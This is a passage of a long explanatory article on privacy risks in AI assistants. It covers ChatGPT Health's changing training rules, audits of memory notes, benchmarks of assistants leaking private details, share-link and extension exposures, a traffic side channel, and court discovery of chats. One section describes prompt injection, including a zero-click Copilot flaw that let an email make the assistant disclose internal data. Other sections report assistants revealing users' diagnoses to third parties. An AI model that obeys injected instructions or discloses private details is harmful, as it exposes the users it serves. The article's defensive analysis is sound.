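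OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page from this period, extended the promise to advertising, stating that OpenAI used Health information, including conversations, memory and files, for neither training nor ads. A later answer on the page, about HIPAA (the US health-privacy law, which does not cover the product), was a little weaker, stating that OpenAI did not train on personal health data in ChatGPT Health "by default". Most readers would probably have taken the unqualified statement as the rule.

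On 23 July, OpenAI opened the feature to US adults generally and dropped the requirement to use a separate space. OpenAI had found that early users held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, a member of the product team says that people find it hard to separate their health from the rest of their lives. Someone planning meals, for instance, may want the assistant to remember an allergy without having to open a different part of the app.

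OpenAI kept the training promise in place after this change and made it more explicit. It said it would not train on connected records, or on conversations that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting" a user had chosen. It also said it would not use either for targeted advertising.

OpenAI then loosened the July default of asking before each use of connected data. From 14 September, new health connections followed the user's general plugin setting, which by default lets ChatGPT use the data when relevant without asking each time. It still asks before sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan based on the data to a running partner. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow access without repeated requests. That is a better reason for making the option easy to find than for making it the default, since up to 30% of Health users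 had not chosen it.

The Health Privacy Notice dated 19 November then set a different rule for training. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may use conversations that refer to connected health data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models. Records synced from a clinic or Apple Health remain excluded from both training and targeted advertising. OpenAI says it uses the conversations to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant".

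| Date in 2026 | Where ChatGPT could use connected data | Training on conversations that used it | Training on the synced records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Only in the separate Health space | No | No |
| 23 July | In any chat, asking first by default | No, whatever the user's setting | No |
| 14 September | In any chat, without asking each time by default for new connections | No change announced | No change announced |
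| 19 November | In any chat | Yes, if the user's settings allow it | No |

The training rule must have changed between 23 July and 19 November, most likely on 19 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* that OpenAI updated the notice alongside an expansion announced that day, which brought the feature to Android phones, the desktop app and the company's always-on agents, called dots. The date on the notice does not by itself show which sentences were new.

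A conversation about a medical record can contain much of the same information as the record itself. Suppose a user connects her medical records to ChatGPT and asks whether her blood sugar is getting worse. ChatGPT reads the last three results and replies with the figures, the dates and a comment on her diabetes medication. OpenAI excludes the synced record from training, but the reply now contains the most important parts of it. If she has left model improvement on, OpenAI may use that conversation for training, although in July it had promised not to.

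Medical information can enter a ChatGPT conversation even when a user hasn't asked about her health. If she has connected her medical records and kept the default permissions, she could ask for a restaurant recommendation and ChatGPT could use a dietary restriction from those records without asking her first. If the reply mentions the restriction, the chat contains medical information, and her ordinary training setting determines whether the chat can be used for training. OpenAI's filtering before training may remove her name but leave the medical detail.

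Removing the data also takes more than one step. In July, OpenAI said it would delete data synced from a source within 30 days of the user disconnecting it, but facts that had already appeared in conversations would stay until the user deleted those conversations. Someone who disconnects her clinic would also have to delete every conversation in which ChatGPT quoted her results.

The wording on advertising became narrower too. In July, OpenAI promised not to target advertisements using either the connected data or the conversations that drew on it. The November notice repeats the promise for the synced data but does not mention the conversations. This omission does not show that OpenAI uses the conversations for advertising, but a user relying on the notice alone no longer has a promise that it won't.

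There is a reasonable case for the new rule, since users can turn off model improvement and the notice shows them where. The excluded conversations were also likely to be among the most useful for improving medical answers, because they show how an assistant handles a real patient's history. But those users had connected their records under a promise that did not require them to find a setting, and some had probably left training on because OpenAI told them it made no difference to these chats. The notice does not distinguish conversations before 19 November from later ones. Under it, OpenAI commits only to posting a new version when the terms change, and "may" send an email or notification if the change is material.

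## When the assistant carries details into other conversations and tasks

If the employee deletes the chat containing her clinic letter, ChatGPT may still have a note of her diagnosis. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that saved notes are stored separately from chats, and deleting one does not delete the other. The note can turn up months later in a conversation about something else, or in a message to her manager.

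### How a detail becomes a note

Suppose the employee mentions to ChatGPT that she has started treatment for depression. In the product's original memory design, the model picks this out as something that may be useful later and saves a short note, such as "User is being treated for depression", using a storage tool called "bio". The product then adds her saved notes to later chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found records from this tool in users' exported data.

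In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the resulting prompt as p = [M ∥ q], where M is the list of notes, q is the new question, and ∥ joins the two texts. In this simple design, the prompt includes every note, whatever the question is about, so the model receives the note about depression even when she asks for a pasta recipe. Outsiders know how this works mainly from getting assistants to reveal their hidden instructions, and the details may differ between products and change without notice.

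OpenAI launched saved notes in April 2024 and a year later added a second method, which it calls dreaming. Saved notes depended on strong cues during a conversation, such as a request to remember a trip. Dreaming runs in the background, going through many past chats to build a picture of the user without being asked. A more capable version began replacing the old system in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, this version also updates what it has stored as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

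The new design is harder for users to inspect because they see a summary instead of a list of notes, and the summary may omit some of what ChatGPT can draw on. The option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant bring up a detail less often but leaves the source in place. Depending on plan and region, the sources can include stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. To remove her diagnosis completely, the employee would have to delete it from the summary, from any saved notes, and from every chat, file or connected app that mentions it. Users can switch back to the older list where OpenAI offers the choice.

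Much less evidence is available about Claude and Gemini than about ChatGPT. Both large audits cover only ChatGPT, and Zaman and Hoque found no memory entries in the data they exported from Claude and Gemini. Pulipaka and colleagues describe Claude as extracting notes at the end of a session, whereas ChatGPT could do so at every turn. Zaman and Hoque instead describe Claude as relying mainly on files and instructions that the user manages, which fits poorly with Anthropic's own example of a preference carried from Tuesday to Thursday. They describe Gemini's memory as closely tied to Google's other services, so a health question might interact with the user's email or calendar. That difference has narrowed now that ChatGPT can also draw on Gmail.

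### Two audits of saved notes

Dash and colleagues examined data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, and found 2,050 notes belonging to 65 of them. To see who had initiated each note, they searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 messages contained such a request, so ChatGPT had created 96% of the notes without a detected request. Zaman and Hoque did the same for 7,051 memory entries from 766 of their donors, using phrases in several languages and allowing for misspellings. They found no request for 95.36% of the entries.

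A keyword search can miss a request that is phrased in unexpected words or that the user made several messages earlier. It can also count a casual question such as "do you remember the news?", an error that Zaman and Hoque adjusted their software to avoid. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella instead used a language model to label 12,112 notes, also from 766 users and evidently the same donors, and found signs of a request in 0.6%. (Zaman and Hoque's total is probably lower because they grouped notes by conversation.) The estimates of how rare requests are differ, but all three analyses found that ChatGPT wrote nearly all the notes without being asked.

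OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to save details without being asked, though its documentation could mislead users about this. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", but the main memory page adds that ChatGPT may also save useful context itself. Dash and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked.

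Their audit found such information anyway. By the definitions in European law, 28% of the notes contained personal data and 7% contained special-category data, most often about health. Health information appeared in only about 90 of the 2,050 notes, but 35% of participants had some stored. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o labelled the notes and agreed with the researchers only 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

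GPT-4o judged that 77% of the notes stated or paraphrased something in the user's history and 4% had no support there, in some cases because GPT-4o could not see a file the user had uploaded. In a few notes, ChatGPT inferred too much about the user from a request. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, it recorded that the user likes Nirvana. The same kind of inference would matter more if someone asked about a disease on a friend's behalf.

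Notes can also describe people who have never used the account. Garimella found identifying information about other people in 5.8% of the notes, including children's names and ages and spouses' employers. More than a quarter of the users had at least one such note. If the sick employee's manager pasted her letter into ChatGPT, her diagnosis could end up in the notes on the manager's account, where she could neither see nor delete it.

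Both audits examined the older saved notes. The newer system draws more widely on past chats, so it may hold more personal information, but the audits cannot show how much. Repeating them would also be difficult because, as far as Zaman and Hoque know, ChatGPT's data export no longer includes memory entries.

### Whether memory concentrates risk

Zaman and Hoque rated 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memory entries as high or extreme risk. These overall scores do not support their claim that memory disproportionately keeps the most sensitive health details. Symptoms such as pain or a rash made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4.3% of those in memory. Dash and colleagues found a similar emphasis on lasting information in notes about users' mental lives, which recorded goals and wishes far more often than passing feelings.

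One of Zaman and Hoque's results seems to point the other way, but it probably rests on an overcount. They report health disclosures in 41% of memory entries, about twice the rate in conversations. But their model gave 5,760 of the 7,051 entries the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserved for text with no personal health data. The remaining 1,291 are 18% of all entries, slightly below the rate for conversations. Most of the other entries labeled as health disclosures probably gave only a person's age or occupation.

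Direct clinical identifiers such as patient numbers, the rarest category, may be more concentrated in memory entries than in conversations. The model labelled 68 memory entries, about 1%, as containing them, compared with 0.35% of conversations. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the labels and risk scores often disagree.

The better argument against memory is that it can keep bringing up a detail after it has stopped being relevant. A person who asks about a cough wants advice about that week's cough, and the conversation is soon buried in a long history. A saved note puts the cough in front of the model again in later conversations. Zaman and Hoque give an example, reworded to protect the user, in which ChatGPT recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and a low evening fever. Without a date, a note about a passing illness reads as if the illness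 were chronic. Their examples show that this can happen, but they do not measure how often.

Dreaming might fix some of these notes, if it can record a cough as past, as it does a trip to Singapore. For other conditions, a correct date is not enough. A note that the employee had depression in 2026 would still be special-category data in 2030, and by then she might be even less willing to have it appear in her work correspondence.

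Memory also gathers identifying details that a user has scattered across many chats, such as a city, an employer and a spouse's first name. In Garimella's analysis of 577 users with at least three notes, a language model rated 83% as at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% as at high risk. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that may contain errors, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, anyone who opened a user's notes would learn about that person much faster than by reading hundreds of chats.

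### When a note reaches someone else

In the mildest form of carry-over, an irrelevant note affects a reply that only the user sees. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with 200 invented cases, each pairing a set of notes with a question from another area of life. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. A user should expect much lower rates in everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as failed if any of three replies failed.

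Carry-over does more harm when the assistant writes to somebody else. Suppose the employee, now back at work, asks for an email telling her manager that a report will be late. The assistant has the note about depression and gives depression as the reason. She might catch the disclosure in a draft, but an agent with permission to send emails could send the message before she reads it.

Researchers have built tests for such cases around contextual integrity, checking whether a model shares what suits the recipient and withholds the rest. In an early test, ConfAIde, GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time (reported in *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). Later tests gave the model tasks to carry out. PrivacyLens examines what an agent shares after looking up information with its tools, and AgentDAM gives an agent a document and a job to do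 on a website. The failures these two look for include telling a manager about a job-search meeting and putting a date of birth in an anonymous post (*InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

CIMemories, designed for assistants with memory, has ten invented people, each with about 147 personal details and about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. GPT-5 judged whether each detail was necessary or inappropriate for each task, answering from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak concerns about privacy. The researchers kept only the judgments on which all three viewpoints agreed. They then gave each model all of a person's details, asked it to write the message for each task five times, and had another model check which details the messages revealed.

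The main score, called the violation rate, is the share of a person's details that the model reveals at least once in a task where they do not belong. Repetition raises this score quickly. If a model reveals a detail in one draft with probability p, the chance that it does so at least once in n independent drafts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 5% chance per draft becomes about 23% over five drafts. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks with one draft each, and it reached 25.1% with five drafts each. Because the score counts every detail revealed at least once, 25.1% does not mean that a quarter of the model's messages leaked something.

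Some of the errors were still serious. Models gave a divorce case number to a company's benefits office, told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence, and told emergency-room staff about a withheld bonus. Models often chose the right subject but shared too much about it. A benefits office may need to know that an employee has divorced, but not the case number.

The test may exaggerate how often this happens in real products. Models were instructed that the details "should be considered" in constructing a response, and every prompt contained the person's full set of details. However, the wording came from a template that outsiders had extracted from ChatGPT, so it was not arbitrary. GPT-5 also helped write the answer key, which may have favoured it over the other models tested.

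### Leaks that never name the condition

The checker in CIMemories counted a detail only if the message stated it in full. InferPriv, from October 2026, also tests whether the recipient could work it out. Huang and colleagues gave five recent models an invented user's notes, including three records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy or religion. The models then answered routine requests about hotels, travel, meals and meetings. A separate language model, playing a curious but honest recipient, read only the request and the reply and made three guesses about the user. The researchers took the rate at which it guessed correctly and subtracted the rate when the sensitive records were absent.

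The table gives results first with an ordinary prompt, then with a prompt that told the model to protect privacy. A case counts as a leak if any of five replies leaked.

| Model | Named the sensitive fact | Recipient guessed it | Met the user's stated needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 25.2% | 95.1% → 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 26.1% → 16.2% | 90.9% → 90.2% |
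| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 19.4% → 16.3% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 55.7% → 27.4% | 97.5% → 96.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 61.3% → 37.4% | 97.1% → 94.8% |

In one example, the assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. The message never mentions diabetes, but a travel coordinator at work could easily guess the condition from it. The assistant could have asked whether the room has a fridge without giving a reason.

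The line between naming a fact and hinting at it is less clear than it appears in the table. The researchers counted a fact as named only if the reply used a word from a fixed list, which for diabetes included "diabetic" and "T1D" but not "insulin". A reply saying that the user would carry insulin on the plane therefore counted as a hint, although most readers would take it as a plain statement. This narrow definition accounts for some of the apparent success in the first column. The second column, on the other hand, is closer to what an attentive reader could learn than to what a typical one would, because most travel coordinators do not make three guesses about a traveller's health or religion.

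Even a reply with no recognisable hint may reveal something. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained an attacker to detect from a reply whether the model's context had included a particular memory. It did better than chance even when the reply never discussed that memory. An ordinary recipient has no such tool, so the kind of leak in the hotel example is more pressing.

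### Why withholding everything also fails

An assistant could score perfectly on privacy by revealing nothing, but it would be useless for many tasks. If a patient asks it to describe her symptoms to emergency staff, leaving out a drug she takes could put her in danger. CIMemories therefore also measures completeness, the share of necessary details that the model includes. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, at 14.8%, but also the lowest completeness, at 44%.

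A model with better judgment can do well on both measures. GPT-5 included 56.6% of the necessary details, almost the same as Qwen-3 32B's 57.6%, but its violation rate was 25.1%, compared with 69.1% for Qwen. The low completeness scores somewhat overstate how much the models left out, because partially paraphrased details counted as missing.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful, but tests of this have had mixed results. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to include only details the message would fail without, it revealed fewer inappropriate details but also omitted more necessary ones. In InferPriv, the privacy prompt almost entirely stopped three models from naming sensitive facts and hardly affected how well they met users' needs.

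Newer models may follow such instructions better, but InferPriv is also an easier test of this skill. In 98 of its 100 combinations of sensitive fact and task, the reply needed nothing from the sensitive records, so a model could ignore them with almost no harm to the reply. A typical CIMemories task has about seven details to share and 84 to withhold, often on the same subject. A prompt that keeps diabetes out of a hotel booking may not help when a letter to an insurer should include one diagnosis but leave out another.

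Another approach is to filter the notes before the model sees them. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only notes that were close enough in meaning to the question. The strictest filter cut irrelevant carry-over from 50% to zero, but it raised failures to use a helpful note from 20% to 97%. When a second language model chose the notes instead, carry-over fell to 31% and failures to use a helpful note rose from 19% to 27%. The best prompt they found asked the model to sort notes by relevance before using them, which balanced the two errors better than telling it to ignore notes by default.

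Training has produced larger improvements, though mostly in small experiments. One method rewards a model for reasoning about what a recipient should learn. According to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, training on about 700 invented examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without harming task performance, and the gains carried over to PrivacyLens. *It Takes Two* (2026) uses a small Qwen model and the CIMemories tasks to compare this method with a newer one, in which a model learns from its own outputs. After 48 tasks, the violation rate was about 26% without extra training, 21% with the earlier method and under 5% with the newer one. That comparison covers only violations, which a model could also reduce by sharing less overall.

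*Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful may cause it to start volunteering remembered details where they do not belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers who fine-tune an assistant this way would therefore need to retest how it handles private details, even if the previous version did well.

For now, the more reliable protection is to keep the notes away from the model when a task does not need them. ChatGPT users can choose "Unpersonalized" before starting a temporary chat to keep existing memories out of the conversation, except for limited safety uses in rare, high-risk situations. If the employee writes to her manager this way, she has to type the dates of her absence herself, but the assistant has no saved note of her diagnosis to put in the email.

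## How outsiders obtain conversations

Even if the assistant keeps the employee's diagnosis out of her email, the clinic letter is still in the chat where she pasted it. She may publish that chat by mistake, or a thief may copy it. Someone watching her network traffic may work out its topic, and a court may order the provider to hand over the chat.

### Share links and public feeds

A share link is a web address for a copy of a conversation, and anyone with the address can read the copy. The employee might create one so her husband can read the assistant's explanation of the letter. If the provider lets search engines list the page, a stranger who searches for the clinic's name could find it.

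In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link to share a chat could tick a box to make the chat "discoverable". Smaller text explained that it might then appear in web searches. Fast Company reported in July that Google listed about 4,500 shared chats, some of them about mental health. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and asked search engines to remove the pages. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, did not offer users such a box, and Forbes reported in August that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations after users pressed the share button.

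Meta's AI app had a public feed where outsiders could read chats without using a search engine. Users had to press two buttons to post a chat, but in June 2025 reporters found medical questions and home addresses on the feed, next to the profile names of people who seemed not to realise they had published anything. Meta then added a warning.

Removing a page from search results does not delete the copies. Mollaeefar and colleagues still found 102,627 shared chats in August 2025, after the controversy had become public. They want providers to scan a chat for private details before creating the link and to explain how permanent a shared page can be. A provider can also tell search engines to ignore shared pages by default, which protects users who never read the warning. The employee's simplest protection is to copy only the explanation into a message to her husband.

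### Exposed databases, browser extensions and stolen passwords

Outsiders can obtain conversations without breaking in when a provider leaves a database unprotected. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it, but Wiz could not establish whether anyone else had found it first. Only the provider can prevent this kind of exposure, by restricting access to its databases and keeping fewer chats in them.

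Browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, can copy chats on the user's device. Many have permission to read the pages a user visits. Encryption doesn't stop them, because the browser has to decrypt a chat to display it. In December 2025, Koi Security reported that a free privacy tool, Urban VPN Proxy, and related extensions were collecting conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. These extensions had more than 8 million users in total. OX Security found two more extensions, with about 900,000 users, that posed as AI sidebars and sent people's ChatGPT and DeepSeek chats to an outside server.

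Those totals count installations, so they may include people who never opened an assistant. The provider's deletion rules didn't protect those who did, because an extension can copy a temporary chat as easily as an ordinary one, and whoever runs the extension keeps the copy after the provider deletes the original. Users can prevent this by removing extensions that can read every page, or by using the assistant in a separate browser profile without them.

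A stolen password exposes the account's whole history. Thieves often get passwords from malicious software that copies everything saved in a browser. Group-IB, another security company, counted 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins in the year to May 2023. That count is old, and it doesn't show how many thieves read the chats. A second login step, such as a code from the user's phone, stops most people who have only the password. Deleting old chats also helps, because a thief who logs in can read only what is still there.

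### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the words of a chat as it crosses the internet, but it does not hide how much data is moving or when. Assistants usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, adds a roughly constant number of bytes, C, to each piece:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

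If each piece of a reply carried 30 bytes of overhead, a piece containing only the word "no" would take up 32 bytes and one containing "depression" would take up 40. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider could record the sizes in order and the time between pieces. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used such sizes to reconstruct plausible wording for an assistant's replies.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether the pattern also reveals the topic of the user's question. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question on one topic, the legality of money laundering. They put each version to 28 models 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups of replies apart and tested them on 20 versions of the question not used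 in training.

A classifier's precision is the share of the conversations it flags that are about the topic. Its recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. The researchers combined the two into a score that is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's Nova models between 71% and 78%.

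Real eavesdroppers would have a harder job because few people ask about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how well eavesdropping would work with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. They projected that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the money laundering conversations with 100% precision for 17 models, and half of them with the same precision for eight of those models.

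These projections are much less certain than "100%" suggests. If r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then:

precision = r / (r + 10,000f)

If the researchers held back a fifth of the unrelated questions for testing, as they did with the target questions, they tested about 2,343 of them. A single false alarm among these would make f equal to 1/2,343 and reduce precision at 50% recall from 100% to 10.5%. They report exactly 10.5% for four of the models, so one question may have caused the difference between a flawless result and a poor one. They acknowledge that they were extrapolating and recommend a conservative reading.

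The experiment also covered only one topic. An eavesdropper interested in depression would have to train a new classifier, which might confuse questions about depression with questions about grief. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and a real eavesdropper could watch the same person over many conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini.

| Countermeasure | How it works | Classifier's score | Drawback |
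|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece | 97.5% → 92.9% | Timing still shows |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake packets | Mixes in meaningless data at random moments | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The reductions look small partly because GPT-4o mini was unusually resistant to these defences. Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested. A small drop in the score can also mean many more false alarms when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on Microsoft's hosted version of GPT-4o mini, but its projected precision was only 2.3% when it caught a tenth of the target conversations. This supports the researchers' view that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks.

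The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. All the published results predate the fixes.

In its accompanying blog post, *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft advises users to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, turn off streaming where possible, or use a VPN, which sends traffic through another company's servers. A VPN hides the traffic pattern from the café's Wi-Fi but lets the VPN company see it, and the case of Urban VPN Proxy shows that not every such company can be trusted.

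Padding is not a permanent fix, because methods for speeding up models can create new patterns. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of a study that tested four such methods. Even when the model's answers were set to vary, an eavesdropper identified the user's query between 24% and 99.6% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

### Assistants with access to private data

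An assistant connected to a user's email or files reads text that other people wrote. A web page or an email can contain instructions aimed at the assistant, and the assistant may follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the assistant can also send messages or open web addresses, a stranger may be able to get private data out of an account without logging in.

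In June 2025, the security company Aim described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. An attacker could have made Copilot disclose internal data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

No filter reliably catches every such instruction, so limiting what the assistant can access and do protects users better. An assistant that summarises web pages does not need access to medical records. One that needs both web pages and medical records can ask the user before it sends anything, although that works only if the user reads the request.

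### The OpenAI copyright case

The largest known transfers of chats to outsiders came from a lawsuit about newspapers and books. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. In April 2025, a dozen similar cases were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The publishers wanted users' chats because these could show how often ChatGPT repeats news articles or substitutes for them. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations.

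On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to stop deleting records of its models' outputs and to store separately any that were due for deletion. Willison points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs of business customers' software, which OpenAI normally kept for 30 days. If the employee had deleted her clinic letter that June, OpenAI would have had to keep a copy past the usual deletion date.

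OpenAI objected publicly to the order. Its duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but chats it had already saved under the order were not automatically deleted on that date.

The two sides had meanwhile been negotiating over a sample. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The publishers accepted, but in October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers went back to court the next day, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. Stein affirmed her rulings on 5 January 2026.

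OpenAI objected that almost all of these users had nothing to do with the case, and that a search would give the publishers the relevant chats without exposing everyone else's. It also relied on an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, in which the court had considered the privacy of the people recorded.

Stein accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of stored chats, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with the material. He also distinguished the wiretap case, because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted" their messages to OpenAI. Chats that did not repeat any news article were still relevant, because they could help show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers. The law did not require Wang to choose the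 least intrusive option. Stein was reviewing her decision for clear error, so his ruling doesn't mean he would have made the same decision.

The argument about voluntary submission is the weakest part of the ruling. It fits an employee who pastes in her own letter, though she submitted it to get an email written. But an employee whose manager pasted in her letter submitted nothing, so only the other safeguards protect her, mainly the removal of identifying details. Whether removing those details makes a chat anonymous is a separate question.

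Removing those details caused another dispute. The fullest account is a July 2026 motion by the publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), asking the court to punish OpenAI. The motion gives only their side but quotes the hearings. OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. Such heavy redaction may protect users well, but it can also remove the evidence the court ordered OpenAI to produce.

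Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. The number matches the combined size of two sets described in the publishers' motion, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. OpenAI had already removed identifying details from both sets for its own use. It had opposed handing over the larger set, partly on privacy grounds. The publishers say OpenAI told them in May that this set had been available for them to inspect since April 2025.

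The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of chats that it should have kept as evidence, including some after the May 2025 order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals. OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In its formal reply in August, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*).

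Users had asked for some of the disputed deletions. A user who deletes a chat expects the provider to destroy it, but the publishers argue that OpenAI had a duty to keep such chats from the day the Times sued. A provider in a lawsuit may be unable to satisfy both the user and the opposing party, and the user usually does not know that the lawsuit affects her chat.

Microsoft handed over 8.2 million Copilot conversations in the same litigation, chosen because they mentioned the publishers' websites. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that an expert for the publishers found 59,545 conversations (0.7%) that shared at least 16 words with news content Copilot had drawn on. More than 99% of the conversations the publishers received therefore contained no such match, even though the parties had selected them for their likely relevance.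 Microsoft presents the 0.7% figure as evidence that copying was rare. The publishers reply that their claims also cover training and competition, which word matches cannot measure.

The dispute over fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission, was still before Stein in November 2026. OpenAI says its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that are not directly relevant. If those controls work, the people reading the chats are mainly lawyers and technical experts looking for news articles, and they have no reason to care who the users are.

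### When the user is the target

Chats can also become evidence about the person who wrote them, which requires keeping them linked to that person. A Washington Post review found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. Waldvogel and De Vynck explain in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that the true number is hard to know because police and lawyers do not have to present everything they collect. Many of the logs came from searches of people's own devices, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. The provider's retention policy would have made little difference in those cases if the chats were still on the phone.

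A teenager known as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, claiming that their platforms had harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a conversation in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that he settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. A lawyer whose firm represented him said that the chats had not affected the outcome.

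Providers sometimes contact the police themselves. TechSpot also describes the case of Darren Zhou in Florida, who repeatedly told ChatGPT about plans to harm a former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which alerted the local police. They found he had been sending her anonymous messages, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. OpenAI says it may contact the police when its reviewers find an "imminent and credible risk" to others, but it has not said how often it does so.

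OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny number for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it excludes chats obtained through phone searches or handed over in civil cases. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to identify an unknown user from the text of prompts. Leaving a name out of a chat would not protect a user from such a search.

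### Whether AI conversations should be privileged

In US law, a protection called privilege lets people keep some conversations out of court, including most of what they tell a lawyer to get legal advice. In February 2026, two federal courts considered whether similar protection covers work done with an AI assistant and reached different results.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Heppner, the former head of a bankrupt financial company, had used Claude on his own while facing fraud charges. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could have the resulting documents. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026), one reason was that the provider's terms allowed it to disclose chats in response to legal demands or in disputes. Another was that Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. Privilege can extend to an outside expert, such as an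 accountant, who helps a lawyer give advice, but Claude did not have that role.

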